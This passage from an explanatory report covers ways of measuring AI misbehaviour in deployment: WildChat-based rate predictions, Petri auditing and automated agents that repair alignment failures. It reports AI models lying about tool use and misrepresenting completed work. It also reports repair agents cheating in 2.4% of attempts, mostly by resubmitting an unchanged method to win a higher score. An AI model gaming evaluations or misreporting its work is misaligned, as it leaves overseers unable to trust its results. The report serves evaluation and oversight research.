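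This works only if the filter correctly identifies the conversations where failures are likely. If the failures occur in conversations that look harmless, sampling the risky group more heavily makes them even less likely to appear. Importance sampling can help when the developer already knows which requests to worry about. With it, Angell and colleagues could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers to a request. Neither method covers tasks absent from past conversations, so developers still need to search deliberately for catastrophic failures, even though such searches don't produce a rate.

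### Measurements that outsiders can make

Researchers without access to a developer's logs can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) checked how well it represents current use. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in production.

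For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three or less on average. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations are old and about two thirds of them contain at most two user messages. It is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but most changes between models are smaller than threefold. A constant error would cancel out when comparing models, so their ranking is a better test of whether WildChat can be used to track a trend. Within each category, the rankings by WildChat rate and by production rate had an average correlation of 0.57. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

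Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. These six mostly concern agentic work and include lying about tools and misrepresenting what the model had completed. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, so an outsider who relied on it would be least able to see changes in agentic use, which is growing.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared everyday chats from WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

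Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is right. One is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs high-stakes situations. The other is that common faults, such as made-up facts or excessive compliance, largely determine Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement provides little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour, and the overall score could improve while a rare kind of sabotage became more common, much as a combined catch rate can hide the loss of one species. Publishing a separate trend for each serious behaviour would reduce the risk of missing such an increase.

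### Automated repairs

Developers can now use AI agents to repair known failures quickly, which makes it more important to keep some measurements separate from the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to a further benchmark.

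The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark. In Petri audits, which the agents had not used as a target, the selected methods reduced the failure in almost every case. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Preventing narrow repairs therefore depended on using varied targets as well as keeping the questions hidden.

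In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to score higher on a Petri audit. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the Petri score was no longer an independent check because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise it.

Repeated attempts can also raise a score by luck. Monitoring identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. Even without cheating, the best of many noisy scores will usually be too high, so a developer should score the winning method again on new prompts before reporting a result.

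Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. If developers apply such repairs widely, scores for known failures could improve much faster than the overall failure rate in deployment. A random sample of real use that the agents cannot access would show how much of the improvement carried over to deployment.
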